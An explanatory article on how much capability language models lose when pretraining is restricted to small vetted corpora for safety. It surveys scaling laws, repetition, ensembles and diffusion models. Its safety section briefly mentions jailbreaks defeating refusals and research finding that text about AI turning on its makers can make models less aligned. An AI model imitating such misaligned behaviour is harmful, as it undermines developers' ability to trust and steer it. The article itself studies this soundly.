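# The capability cost of restricting AI pretraining to small curated corpora for safety

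## What it means to restrict a pretraining corpus, and why it is proposed for safety

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In this stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, called a corpus. The corpus for current models includes much of the public web, along with books, computer code and scientific papers, and nobody has read more than a small fraction of it. Some safety researchers propose training models only on text that people or trusted AI systems have examined and approved. They hope that a model will be less dangerous if it is not trained on the worst of the web.

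Developers already remove spam, duplicates and gibberish because doing so makes models better. A developer who restricts the corpus for safety may have to accept a worse model. How much worse depends on what the developer removes and how much text remains.

### How pretraining works

Software first splits the text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. The model then predicts each token in the corpus from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the correct tokens more probable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes this as training a predictor on a very large corpus, and argues that the other methods in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence this process produces.

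An epoch is one full pass over the corpus. A model trained for four epochs on a 10-billion-token corpus has trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 10 billion are unique. Published counts also depend on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a training run of 12.5 trillion tokens, which would be more than 15 trillion under any of the other tokenizers in its comparison, so a gap of a fifth between two models' counts may come entirely from their tokenizers.

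Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that developers held out of training. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next in that text. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is easier to picture. A loss of 1.94 gives a perplexity of about 7, equivalent to the uncertainty of picking among seven equally likely tokens.

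Loss is a limited measure of restricted models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants. Loss also depends on the choice of held-out text. A model trained only on textbooks will predict forum arguments poorly, which may not matter to its developer.

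Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, follows a rule of thumb:

C = 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model reads, including repeats. The six comes from two operations per parameter to make each prediction and about four more to work out the adjustment. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its larger model, V4-Pro, trained on 33 trillion tokens. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token, and setting N to 49 billion gives roughly 10^25 operations. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

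### The Chinchilla scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size and amount of training data. Researchers train many small models, fit a curve to the results and use it to forecast a large run before paying for it. The standard one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models, and it takes its name from Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model they built to test their conclusions:

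L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is a floor that no model can get below, because the preceding words rarely determine the next one. A/N^α is the penalty for a model too small to represent all the patterns in the text, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the penalty for training on too little text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "what the data was too limited to teach". The constants A, B, α and β come from the fit.

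The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28) give an estimate of how a small corpus affects loss. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula's terms for irreducible loss, model size and data come to 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16, for a loss of about 1.94. If the developer could approve only 100 billion tokens and the model were trained on each of them once, the data term would rise to 0.34. Even an infinitely large model would then have a loss of 2.03, worse than Chinchilla's, so under this formula no increase in model size makes up for the missing text. *Chinchilla Scaling*, a 2024 replication attempt, partly reconstructed the original data and arrived at different constants. They narrow the gap, but the infinitely large model's loss is still higher, at 2.01 against Chinchilla's 1.97.

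The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should double the number of tokens whenever they double the number of parameters. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the usual rule. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio varies with compute raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β). The two exponents are nearly equal, so this power is close to zero and the ratio barely changes with compute.

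In practice, developers train on far more than the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. As the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the ratio minimises loss only for a fixed training budget, and a company with many users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer because it is cheaper to run. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on about 670 tokens for each parameter the model uses on a given token. This figure is only loosely comparable with 20, because the Chinchilla ratio comes from models that use all their parameters on every token. Even so, a corpus that is large enough by that ratio can still be much smaller than developers now want.

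The law is a rough guide for the largest models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested it on runs bigger than those used to fit it and found that its errors grew with the gap in compute. The law also treats every token as new, as Lovelace and colleagues note. A developer with a small corpus would almost certainly repeat it, and repeated text needs a different formula. D also counts tokens regardless of their content, so a page of a physics textbook adds as much to it as a page of insults.

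### Three degrees of restriction

The pretraining corpora that a restriction would shrink have grown about a hundredfold since 2020. GPT-3 and most of its contemporaries trained on about 300 billion tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) about 8.2 trillion. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would fill about 330 million books at 100,000 tokens each. Some developers have stopped publishing the figure. NVIDIA's page for the newer Kimi K3, for example, lists the size of its text training data as undisclosed.

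"Restricting the corpus" can mean very different things against that background.

| Restriction | What the developer does | Rough size of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| Topic filtering | Removes text on a chosen subject and keeps the rest | Over 90% of the corpus, so still trillions of tokens |
| Quality selection | Keeps only the text that scores best on some measure, such as educational value | A few billion to about a trillion tokens |
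| Approved text only | Starts from nothing and admits text after review, or has a trusted model write it | About 100 billion tokens for a million vetted books; for synthetic text, whatever the developer can pay for |

Topic filtering removes little text. Under the original Chinchilla constants, removing 1 percent of a 33-trillion-token corpus raises the loss by about 0.0002. Any real drop in capability must come from losing the knowledge in the removed text, including harmless knowledge that appeared alongside the dangerous kind.

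Developers often filter pretraining data by quality for reasons unrelated to safety. FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, keeps about 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in its source collection. However, a classifier selects the pages, and nobody has approved them individually.

A curated corpus includes only documents that someone has approved, unlike a topic filter, which keeps everything except documents identified as a problem. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs about five hours to read a book, so reviewing a million books would take 2,500 working years. The resulting corpus would be a third of the size of GPT-3's training run and 0.3 percent of the size of DeepSeek's. A larger approved corpus would require machines to review the text or write it.

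### The safety reasons

The simplest reason to restrict a pretraining corpus is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Developers normally teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after pretraining, when it has already learned that knowledge. Users get around those refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safety training, and further training can erode the refusals even when its purpose is harmless. A model that was never trained on instructions for making a nerve agent can reveal much less if its refusals fail. This argument is strongest for specialised knowledge that a model could not easily reconstruct. Experiments on filtering out weapons-related text suggest that a topic filter may be enough to exclude such knowledge.

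A separate worry is that a model will imitate harmful text in its training data. A pretrained model learns to continue text of every kind, including lies, threats and stories in which AI systems turn on their makers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers some direct evidence that discussion of misaligned AI in the pretraining data can make the finished model less aligned, meaning less inclined to act as its developers intend. The same experiments also weaken the case for a small corpus, because adding many synthetic examples of AI systems behaving well notably improved alignment even when the bad examples were left in.

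The last reason is that a small corpus is easier to audit. Researchers cannot yet determine a model's values from its parameters, but they can read the documents it is trained on. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) proposes that reviewers read a random sample of the corpus and use ordinary audit statistics to estimate how much of the rest is bad. If they read 10,000 documents and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 are bad. That rate applies to a corpus of any size, but the number of bad documents it allows grows with the corpus. It allows up to about 300 in a library of a million documents and about three million in a web corpus of 10 billion, which could be enough to teach a model something. The argument for auditing is therefore largely an argument for small corpora. Young concedes that auditing has a gap at any size, because a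 chemistry textbook, a hardware catalogue and a logistics tutorial might each pass review and still add up to a dangerous capability.

### Three proposals

In July 2024 Roger Dearnaley made the proposal that moves furthest from web text, in a LessWrong post titled *A "Bitter Lesson" Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI*. Dearnaley proposes training a model entirely on synthetic text, meaning text written or rewritten by another model. The post first considers a corpus in which every character cares only for the good of humanity, but rejects it because a model trained on it would know nothing about real people and might misjudge them badly.

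In the corpus Dearnaley settles on, humans have their ordinary motives, including greed and deceit, while AI systems always act for the collective well-being of humanity and comment whenever a human does something bad. Markers show where an AI's words begin and end. In use, the model starts in the AI's voice, and the software halts it if it generates the marker that ends AI speech. The model would still understand criminals, but it could speak as one only inside a labelled quotation. The plan therefore restricts what the model imitates far more than what it knows. In a later post, *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, Dearnaley welcomed a paper that had tested some of the follow-on ideas, including the use of markers to label good and bad behaviour.

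Extrapolating from GPT-4 with the Chinchilla ratio, Dearnaley estimates that a model with human-level abilities would need up to a quadrillion tokens, or ten billion books. Paying human authors $10,000 a book would cost $100 trillion. Having a language model write and check the text, in about ten passes at 2024 prices, would cost about $40 billion, compared with a guess of $100 billion for the training run itself. A quadrillion tokens now looks like far more than a strong model needs. At DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, the same arithmetic gives about $1.2 billion. The plan also assumes that training on synthetic text works as well as training on the human text it replaces, even when the generator is no more capable than the model being trained, which is harder to establish than the financial cost.

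Young starts from the ordinary web corpus and shrinks it. A developer trains a model, has it score every document against a written constitution (a statement of what content is acceptable), discards the documents that fail, trains a new model on the remainder and repeats. Because documents are only removed, never added, the process must eventually stop, when a model trained on the remaining corpus passes every document in it. If each round removes a fraction p of the remaining harmful text, then (1 − p)^n of the original harmful text remains after n rounds. A second round can be worthwhile even if it removes a smaller fraction than the first. For example, removing 80 percent and then half of what is left removes 90 percent in total.

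On capability, Young offers a bound:

K ≥ 1 − S × |B|/|U|

S is the share of harmful documents removed, and K is the share of useful documents kept. |U| is the number of useful documents, and |B| is the number that are both useful and harmful. If |B|/|U| is 1/50, removing every harmful document should remove no more than 2 percent of the useful ones. The paper states this bound for any subset of the original corpus, but an empty corpus is a counterexample, with S = 1 and K = 0. The bound requires a filter that keeps harmless documents and does not disproportionately remove dual-use ones. A careful topic filter might come close to this, but a corpus of approved text does not, because almost everything it leaves out is harmless. K also counts documents, and nobody knows how much each one contributes to a model's ability.

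Young ran no experiments but suggests five to ten rounds with a medium-sized model as a cheap test. A developer who did the same at full scale would pay for pretraining again in every round. The filter could also get worse if a model must have seen harmful text to recognise it.

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose raising a model somewhat like a child. They would rewrite the corpus as the first-person experience of a single individual, who reads *Moby Dick*, learns forestry from a kind grandfather and talks with teachers and family. The material would run from simple to complex, instead of being shuffled as in ordinary pretraining, and all of it would reflect the chosen values from the first token. They conjecture that knowledge and values learned together would be hard to separate later.

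They also want a large corpus. They speak of terabytes or petabytes of text, which is 250 billion to 250 trillion tokens at about four bytes a token. Existing models would do the rewriting. They describe the more ambitious rewriting as a larger one-off effort but give no figure for it. Like Dearnaley's plan, the proposal depends on the rewritten text passing on the teacher model's full knowledge and skill.

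### Capability cost and safety tax

The capability cost of a restriction is the performance lost because of it, at equal training compute unless stated otherwise. Compute is held equal because a small corpus also makes for a short training run. At the same model size, one pass over 100 billion tokens takes 1/330 of the compute of a pass over 33 trillion, so comparing those two models would mix up the effect of the data with the effect of using less compute. A fair test lets the developer using the restricted corpus put the saved compute into a larger model or more epochs.

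The safety tax is broader, covering any extra cost or lost performance that a developer accepts to make a system safer. Dearnaley's $40 billion and the extra rounds of training in Young's scheme would both count as safety taxes even if the resulting models were as capable as any others.

Experiments can at least partly show how much capability a model loses at each degree of restriction. It is a separate question whether a developer could continue to accept that loss while rivals train on everything. Aydin and colleagues recognize part of this difficulty, which is that companies building products on a base model may prefer a neutral one that they can adapt to any purpose. They reply that a product has little competitive advantage if a cunning prompt can subvert it. That argument may persuade a bank choosing a customer-service system. It is less likely to persuade a user who wants the most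 capable model available, and it will not persuade someone who wants the dangerous knowledge and can get it from an unrestricted model.

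## How far a small corpus can be stretched by repeating it

Repeating a small corpus helps at first because a model does not learn everything in a document from one pass. After enough passes it starts to overfit, which means it memorises the documents and gets worse at predicting new text while still getting better at predicting the training text.

### Effective data

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues give the standard estimate of the value of repeating data in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, including repeats. At a fixed compute budget, four epochs over a corpus gave almost the same loss as one epoch over four times as much text. With more repetition, the benefit of each additional pass shrank towards zero.

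They summarised this in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss as the repeated text:

Effective data = U(1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra epochs after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15.4. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula by assuming that each pass is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. That fraction is about 6 percent here, so the first few repeats are worth nearly as much as new text, the eleventh is worth about half as much, and all the repeats together can never be worth more than 15.4 times the original corpus.

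For a corpus of 100 billion tokens, or about a million books, four epochs give about 373 billion effective tokens and 16 epochs give 1.06 trillion. More repetition can't raise the total above about 1.64 trillion, which is a little more than Chinchilla's training data and about 5 percent of DeepSeek's 33 trillion. In the Chinchilla formula, with the original constants, 16 epochs would cut the penalty for too little data from 0.34 to about 0.18. The penalty at 33 trillion tokens is 0.07, so 16 epochs would close roughly 60 percent of the gap between the small corpus and DeepSeek's.

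These figures depend on R*, and other teams have found quite different values for it. Some of the variation comes from weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorisation. The table shows the results of applying five fits to the same 100 billion tokens.

| Source of the fit | R* | 4 epochs | 16 epochs | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
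| Lovelace and colleagues, ordinary weight decay | 7.8 | 349 billion | 763 billion | 875 billion |
| Lovelace and colleagues, strong weight decay | 14.0 | 370 billion | 1.02 trillion | 1.50 trillion |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 15.4 | 373 billion | 1.06 trillion | 1.64 trillion |
| Muennighoff's runs, refitted by Lovelace and colleagues | 23.8 | 382 billion | 1.21 trillion | 2.48 trillion |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues, standard models | 31.2 | 386 billion | 1.29 trillion | 3.22 trillion |

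At four epochs, the highest estimate is only about 10 percent above the lowest. The ceilings differ by a factor of almost four.

### When more epochs make a model worse

The formula's main fault is that effective data always rises with the number of epochs, whatever the value of R*. It therefore can't account for real training runs in which an extra epoch does harm. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, point out that Muennighoff's team acknowledged the problem and removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting the formula.

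Lovelace and colleagues measured the damage directly. They fitted the Chinchilla law to runs of a single epoch, used it to predict longer runs as if every repeated token were new, and took the difference between the prediction and the actual loss as the cost of repetition. The simplest version of their law is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The first three terms are the Chinchilla law with repeats counted as fresh text. The last is an overfitting penalty, with P fitted at about 0.023 under ordinary weight decay. The penalty grows with every extra epoch and with N/U, the number of parameters per unique token, since a larger model has more room to memorise a small corpus. In a fuller version with four fitted constants, the penalty grows roughly as R to the power 1.7, where R is the number of repeats, so each extra epoch adds more to the penalty than the one before.

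Their grid covered models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters and corpora of 50 million to 6 billion tokens, with up to 16 epochs. The repeated runs used for the fit went up to only 500 million parameters and 800 million tokens. Across those runs, the effective-data formula explained 58 percent of the variation in loss, the simple penalty 95 percent, and the fuller penalty 99 percent.

A good fit to past runs is a weak test of a law, so the team also used each law to plan new runs. For a given corpus and compute budget, they calculated the model size and number of epochs that should give the lowest loss under each law, then trained a model with each combination.

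| Corpus and compute | Chinchilla law | Effective-data law | Overfitting-penalty law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million tokens, 5 × 10^18 operations | 280M parameters, 12 epochs: perplexity 25.3 | 500M, 7 epochs: 23.9 | 700M, 5 epochs: 22.9 |
| 500 million tokens, 10^19 operations | 390M, 8 epochs: 19.0 | 550M, 6 epochs: 18.7 | 700M, 5 epochs: 18.5 |
| 500 million tokens, 2 × 10^19 operations | 700M, 10 epochs: 20.4 | 950M, 7 epochs: 19.3 | 2.2B, 3 epochs: 17.7 |

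The penalty law's choice did best each time, though only narrowly in the middle case. The last two rows use the same corpus, and a developer who followed either of the older laws there would have doubled the compute and ended up with a worse model. The penalty law's choice for the larger budget did best even though it was more than twice the size of any model in the original grid.

Muennighoff and colleagues recommended smaller models trained for more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues, who recommend the opposite, trace the disagreement to the Chinchilla constants in the effective-data formula, which Muennighoff's team had fitted to the earlier Chinchilla experiments instead of their own. Those constants explained only 71 percent of the variation among Muennighoff's single-epoch runs, where repetition plays no part. Refitting the constants to those runs raised this to 99 percent and reversed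 the recommendation to larger models and fewer epochs.

Carefully chosen text may not tolerate more repetition than ordinary web pages. When Lovelace and colleagues repeated their sweep on FineWeb-Edu, a heavily filtered educational collection, overfitting set in after about as many epochs. The penalty constant was 0.022, almost the same as before.

### What a repeated token is worth

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated tokens without fitting a scaling law. They trained models for a single epoch on different amounts of text and plotted the loss. For each run that repeated its data, they used this curve to find how much fresh text would have given the same loss. For example, if four epochs over 1 billion tokens matched one epoch over 3.4 billion, the 3 billion repeated tokens reduced the loss as much as 2.4 billion more fresh ones would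 have, so each was worth 0.8 of a fresh token on average.

A second epoch turned out to be nearly as good as new text, at 0.87 to 1.02 of its value. The average value of repeated tokens then fell, reaching one half at about

2.7(D/N)^0.24 epochs

where D/N is the number of tokens per parameter, counting repeats. That is four or five epochs for budgets up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. A model trained for a long time relative to its size can therefore tolerate more repetition.

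This formula does not directly give the best number of epochs for a corpus that cannot grow. To find it, Chai and Xiong trained models of eight sizes on the same 1 billion tokens. Loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model of 127 million parameters, 8 for the next size up, and just under 4 for a model of 2 billion. Training for four epochs also helped the larger models less, with the average repeated token worth 0.81 of a fresh one at 59 million parameters and 0.59 at 1 billion. Applied to four epochs of 100 billion tokens at the same ratios of text to parameters, those values give 343 billion and 277 billion effective tokens, compared with 373 billion from Muennighoff's formula.

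A fixed corpus also limits how much compute a developer can put to good use. With 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong predict the lowest loss for a model of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs, and within the range they tested, more compute raises the loss. If the model is scaled up in proportion to the corpus, the best model for 100 billion unique tokens would have about 33 billion parameters and take about 10^23 operations to train. DeepSeek used about a hundred times as much compute on V4-Pro. On this recipe, a developer with a small corpus could not make full use of a large data centre.

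Both teams' formulas can be used to estimate the best number of epochs over 100 billion tokens:

| Formula | 12.5-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Chai and Xiong, fixed corpus | 13 | 5 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, simple penalty | 7 | 2 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, fuller penalty | 2 or 3 | 1 |

The ratios of text to parameters here are within the range that both teams tested, but the corpus is at least 100 times larger than those used to fit these formulas. The two versions of the penalty law come from the same experiments and fit them well, yet their estimates differ by a factor of two or more. All three formulas give fewer epochs for the larger model.

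### Why the studies seem to disagree

Researchers disagree about whether repetition harms larger models more than smaller ones, less, or about the same. Chai and Xiong show that most of this disagreement comes from what each experiment held fixed. In their runs, the amount that repetition added to the loss, compared with training on fresh text at equal compute, depended almost entirely on R × N/U. The same quantity appears in Lovelace's simple penalty, although the two teams used different optimisers and text.

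When a model grows but its corpus doesn't, the ratio of parameters to unique tokens (N/U) rises and repetition hurts more. Growing the corpus in proportion to the model keeps N/U constant. Chai and Xiong did this with models of 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, and the best number of epochs on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4. In another experiment, they trained each model on a total of 20 tokens per parameter and drew half of those tokens from a subset repeated eight times. Going from 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters reduced the harm from that repetition by a third on web text and a fifth on code.

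A repeated run can look good compared with a single epoch over the same corpus but poor compared with an equally long run on fresh text. A developer can use the first comparison to decide whether to keep training. The capability cost of a restriction depends on the second, because rivals with unrestricted corpora would be using fresh text. A developer that has approved all the text its budget allows has a fixed corpus, so it faces the discouraging result that larger models can use fewer epochs.

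*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeated tokens become less effective as the number of tokens per parameter rises, while Chai and Xiong find the reverse. The earlier result comes from a fitted law, and where the loss curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in such a law causes a large error in effective data. When Chai and Xiong inferred values from a law fitted to their own data, the trend disappeared, which is a reason to trust their direct measurements more.

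Small pilot experiments can mislead because the best number of repeats can change with model size, which is also why the studies diverge. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, repeated 100 million tokens of mathematical text within a mixture that was one-fifth general web text. Sixteen repeats beat eight at 50 million parameters, but at 520 million, eight beat 16 in all twelve paired runs, with a loss about 0.5 lower and half as many training tokens.

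The type of text and the order of the repeats also matter. When Chai and Xiong trained a small model separately on seven sources, the model trained on code had degraded noticeably by 16 epochs, while the one trained on books had not degraded at all. This is mildly encouraging for a library of vetted books. Repeating each portion of the corpus several times in a row, instead of going through the whole corpus each time, raised loss by as much as 0.46 bits per byte, compared with about 0.01 for four ordinary epochs near the Chinchilla ratio.

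A developer can also repeat a scarce corpus more times by mixing it with plentiful other text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, ran more than 2,000 experiments and found that models could train on the scarce part 15 to 20 times, because the rest of the mixture supplied fresh tokens. Mixing suits a developer who wants to give a small approved collection extra weight within a web corpus, but it does not help one who refuses to train on anything unapproved.

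Sedova and colleagues also compared repeating a small, high-quality set with relaxing the filter. They scored web documents for quality and built one target set of 26 million tokens from the top 1 percent, and a larger one from documents between the 90th and 99th percentiles. After 30 billion training tokens, loss on high-quality text was 2.80 with the smaller set and 2.33 with the larger one. A developer running out of excellent text may therefore do better to approve slightly lower-quality text than to keep repeating what it has.

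### What better training recovers

Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, and most of the other repeated runs so far used settings that developers had tuned for a single pass over fresh text. Kim and colleagues asked how much a developer with unlimited compute could get out of a fixed corpus by changing the training method. They started with 200 million tokens of web text. Their baseline already repeated the corpus, using the number of epochs and the model size that gave the lowest loss, 3.75.

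They first raised weight decay. The best setting for their larger models was 3.2, compared with a usual value of 0.1. Larger models then kept improving where the baseline had begun to overfit, and the fitted curve levelled off at 3.43. Lovelace and colleagues later found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cuts the overfitting penalty by about 70 percent. It also makes a single-epoch model slightly worse, so it helps only when the corpus is small relative to the available compute. With 250 million tokens and 10^19 operations, the higher weight decay lowered perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3.

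The other change was to train an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models that differ only in their random starting point and the order of the text. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns from the same corpus. Kim and colleagues extrapolated to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size and got a loss of 3.17. They estimate that the baseline would need 5.17 times as much data to match it, or about 1 billion tokens, which is within the range where they had trained the baseline. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the baseline would with 3.75 times as much data. For their best single model, the figure was 2.09 times.

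Ensembles take a lot of compute to run, because every member has to process every prompt. Kim and colleagues avoided this with distillation, in which one model learns from the output of another. They had eight models of 300 million parameters generate text together, then trained a single new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original corpus. The new model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement. This method suits a safety-restricted corpus because the models that generate the text have trained only on approved documents, so the text brings in no outside knowledge. Even distilling a single model into a fresh copy of itself reduced the loss.

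The gains carried over to simple benchmarks, where the best ensemble beat the best baseline model by about 9 percent on average. In a separate test, the team continued pretraining Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight scored 40.6 percent on mathematics questions, compared with 39.2 percent for ordinary training on 73 billion tokens. But Llama had already trained on an enormous general corpus, so this result is weak evidence about models trained from scratch.

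If the factor of 5.17 held at 100 billion tokens, a curated corpus of that size would be equivalent to 517 billion tokens repeated and trained on in the ordinary way. Kim and colleagues tested corpora of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens and found about the same gain throughout. Their fitted curves suggest that the factor stays constant, but 100 billion tokens is more than 60 times the size of the largest corpus they tested.

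These methods would take a lot of compute, but not an absurd amount. Training five models of 1.4 billion parameters, each for 16 epochs on 200 million tokens, takes around 10,000 times as much compute as a single pass over the same tokens at the Chinchilla ratio. Scaled up in proportion, a 100-billion-token corpus would need five models of 700 billion parameters and about 3 × 10^25 operations, or three times the compute of DeepSeek's run. The methods let a developer turn surplus compute into a better model, which the ordinary recipe does not, but a model trained on the restricted corpus would still be less capable than an unrestricted one trained with the same compute.

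Later results have added to these gains. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens and varied the batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates to its parameters. With a typical batch, the model stopped improving after eight epochs, at a loss of 3.12. With a batch one-eighth as large, it improved for 20 epochs and reached 2.98, probably because small batches make the updates noisier, which makes memorisation harder. Cutting the documents into new sequences every epoch and changing how the model handles its vocabulary extended this to 32 epochs and a loss of 2.95. Chai and Xiong's 2-billion-parameter model, trained on a corpus of the same size, had peaked before its fourth epoch. The best number of epochs evidently depends on the training recipe at least as much as on the text.

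Training with small batches is slow, because the updates have to happen one after another and extra chips do little to speed them up. Min estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion unique tokens would take over 20 years to get close to its best loss. A pass over a curated corpus of 100 billion tokens is a hundred times shorter, so the problem should be milder.

Other methods give smaller improvements or need less compute. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on text with random words hidden as well as on the original text. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data. *q0* (2026) describes a way to build an ensemble from snapshots taken during a training run, instead of training every member from scratch.

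### Diffusion language models

The largest claims for data efficiency concern masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides, rather than to predict the next token. Each epoch hides different tokens, so a repeated document gives the model a new exercise.

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 standard and 100 diffusion language models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens, for up to 800 epochs. On 100 million tokens, the best standard model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 and was still improving. They estimate that diffusion models learn almost as much from repeated text as from fresh text for up to 100 epochs, and their fitted R* is about 494, compared with 31 for standard models. In the effective-data formula, an R* of 494 would raise the limit on effective data from a 100-billion-token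 corpus to about 49 trillion tokens, more than DeepSeek's entire training run. If that were right, training on a small corpus would hardly be a handicap.

Testing whether diffusion models overtake standard models on a repeated corpus of 100 billion tokens would take a great deal of compute. Diffusion models learn more slowly at first, and Prabhudesai and colleagues find that the compute needed for them to overtake standard models grows with the corpus size to the power 2.17. Their formula gives about 1.6 × 10^26 operations for 100 billion tokens, which is some 16 times the compute of DeepSeek's run and more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models.

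The comparison was also unfair to standard models, which were trained with the usual weight decay of 0.1. Xu and colleagues repeated it on 100 million tokens with models of 257 million parameters. At the usual setting, the diffusion model had the lower loss, 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay, the standard model improved to 3.42 and the diffusion model to 3.48. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so we can say at most that the two are about level.

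Researchers disagree somewhat about the source of the remaining benefit. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes it mainly to the random hiding of tokens, and finds that standard models do as well or better with similar random disruption and weight decay. Prabhudesai and colleagues had seen no improvement from hiding tokens in standard models, although training them on text in 16 different orders nearly closed the gap with diffusion models. Weight decay likely explains the lack of improvement, since Xu and colleagues found that hiding tokens did help once weight decay was strong enough. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also borrows techniques from diffusion models without changing the standard design. A developer with a small corpus can probably get most of the advantage without switching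 to diffusion, but that advantage looks closer to a factor of a few than to hundreds.

### The gap in scale

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models and corpora far smaller than anyone would use for a serious product.

| Study | Largest model in the repeated runs | Largest repeated corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Lovelace and colleagues, runs behind the fit | 500 million parameters | 800 million tokens |
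| Chai and Xiong, fixed-corpus runs | 2 billion | 1 billion |
| Kim and colleagues, pretraining from scratch | 1.4 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Xu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 400 million |
| Min | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues, diffusion | 2.5 billion | 500 million |

Muennighoff's runs used larger models than any of these, with up to 9 billion parameters. Chai and Xiong used more unique data in their main grid, whose stated range extends to about 54 billion tokens, but only for two epochs and a model of 361 million parameters. The data-size experiments in the newest work, *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (November 2026), are smaller, with a model of 85 million parameters and at most 100 million unique tokens. Microsoft repeated synthetic text heavily when it trained phi-4, a much larger model, but that was not a controlled test of repetition.

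The small experiments may underestimate how many times a larger corpus can usefully be repeated. In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) prove that for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, the number of useful epochs grows with the size of the dataset, and in one case they analyse, with the logarithm of that size. Their language-model runs, with up to 200 billion tokens counting repeats, showed the same pattern. If it continues, a corpus of 100 billion tokens could usefully be repeated more times than the corpora of roughly 1 billion in most of these studies, and it would be a mistake to use a single R* for corpora of every size.

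Under ordinary weight decay, the fuller penalty law from Lovelace and colleagues gives the opposite result. The penalty for each repeat increases as the model and the corpus grow together, which is why the law limits a 70-billion-parameter model to one epoch over 100 billion tokens. Under strong weight decay, the fitted constants change and this increase almost disappears. A developer planning to repeat a small corpus at full scale would therefore want to choose the weight decay first, but the right setting for a model of that size has to be extrapolated.

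## Whether better text can replace more text

Training repeatedly on 100 billion tokens can be as useful as training once on perhaps one to three trillion. A model also learns more from some pages than from others, so a curated corpus of excellent text might make up for its small size.

### How quality selection works

Grading billions of web pages with a large language model is too expensive, so developers have a strong model grade a small sample, then train a classifier, a small and fast program, to predict the grades. The classifier scores the whole collection, and the developers keep only the documents with high scores. The educational pages in FineWeb-Edu were selected this way.

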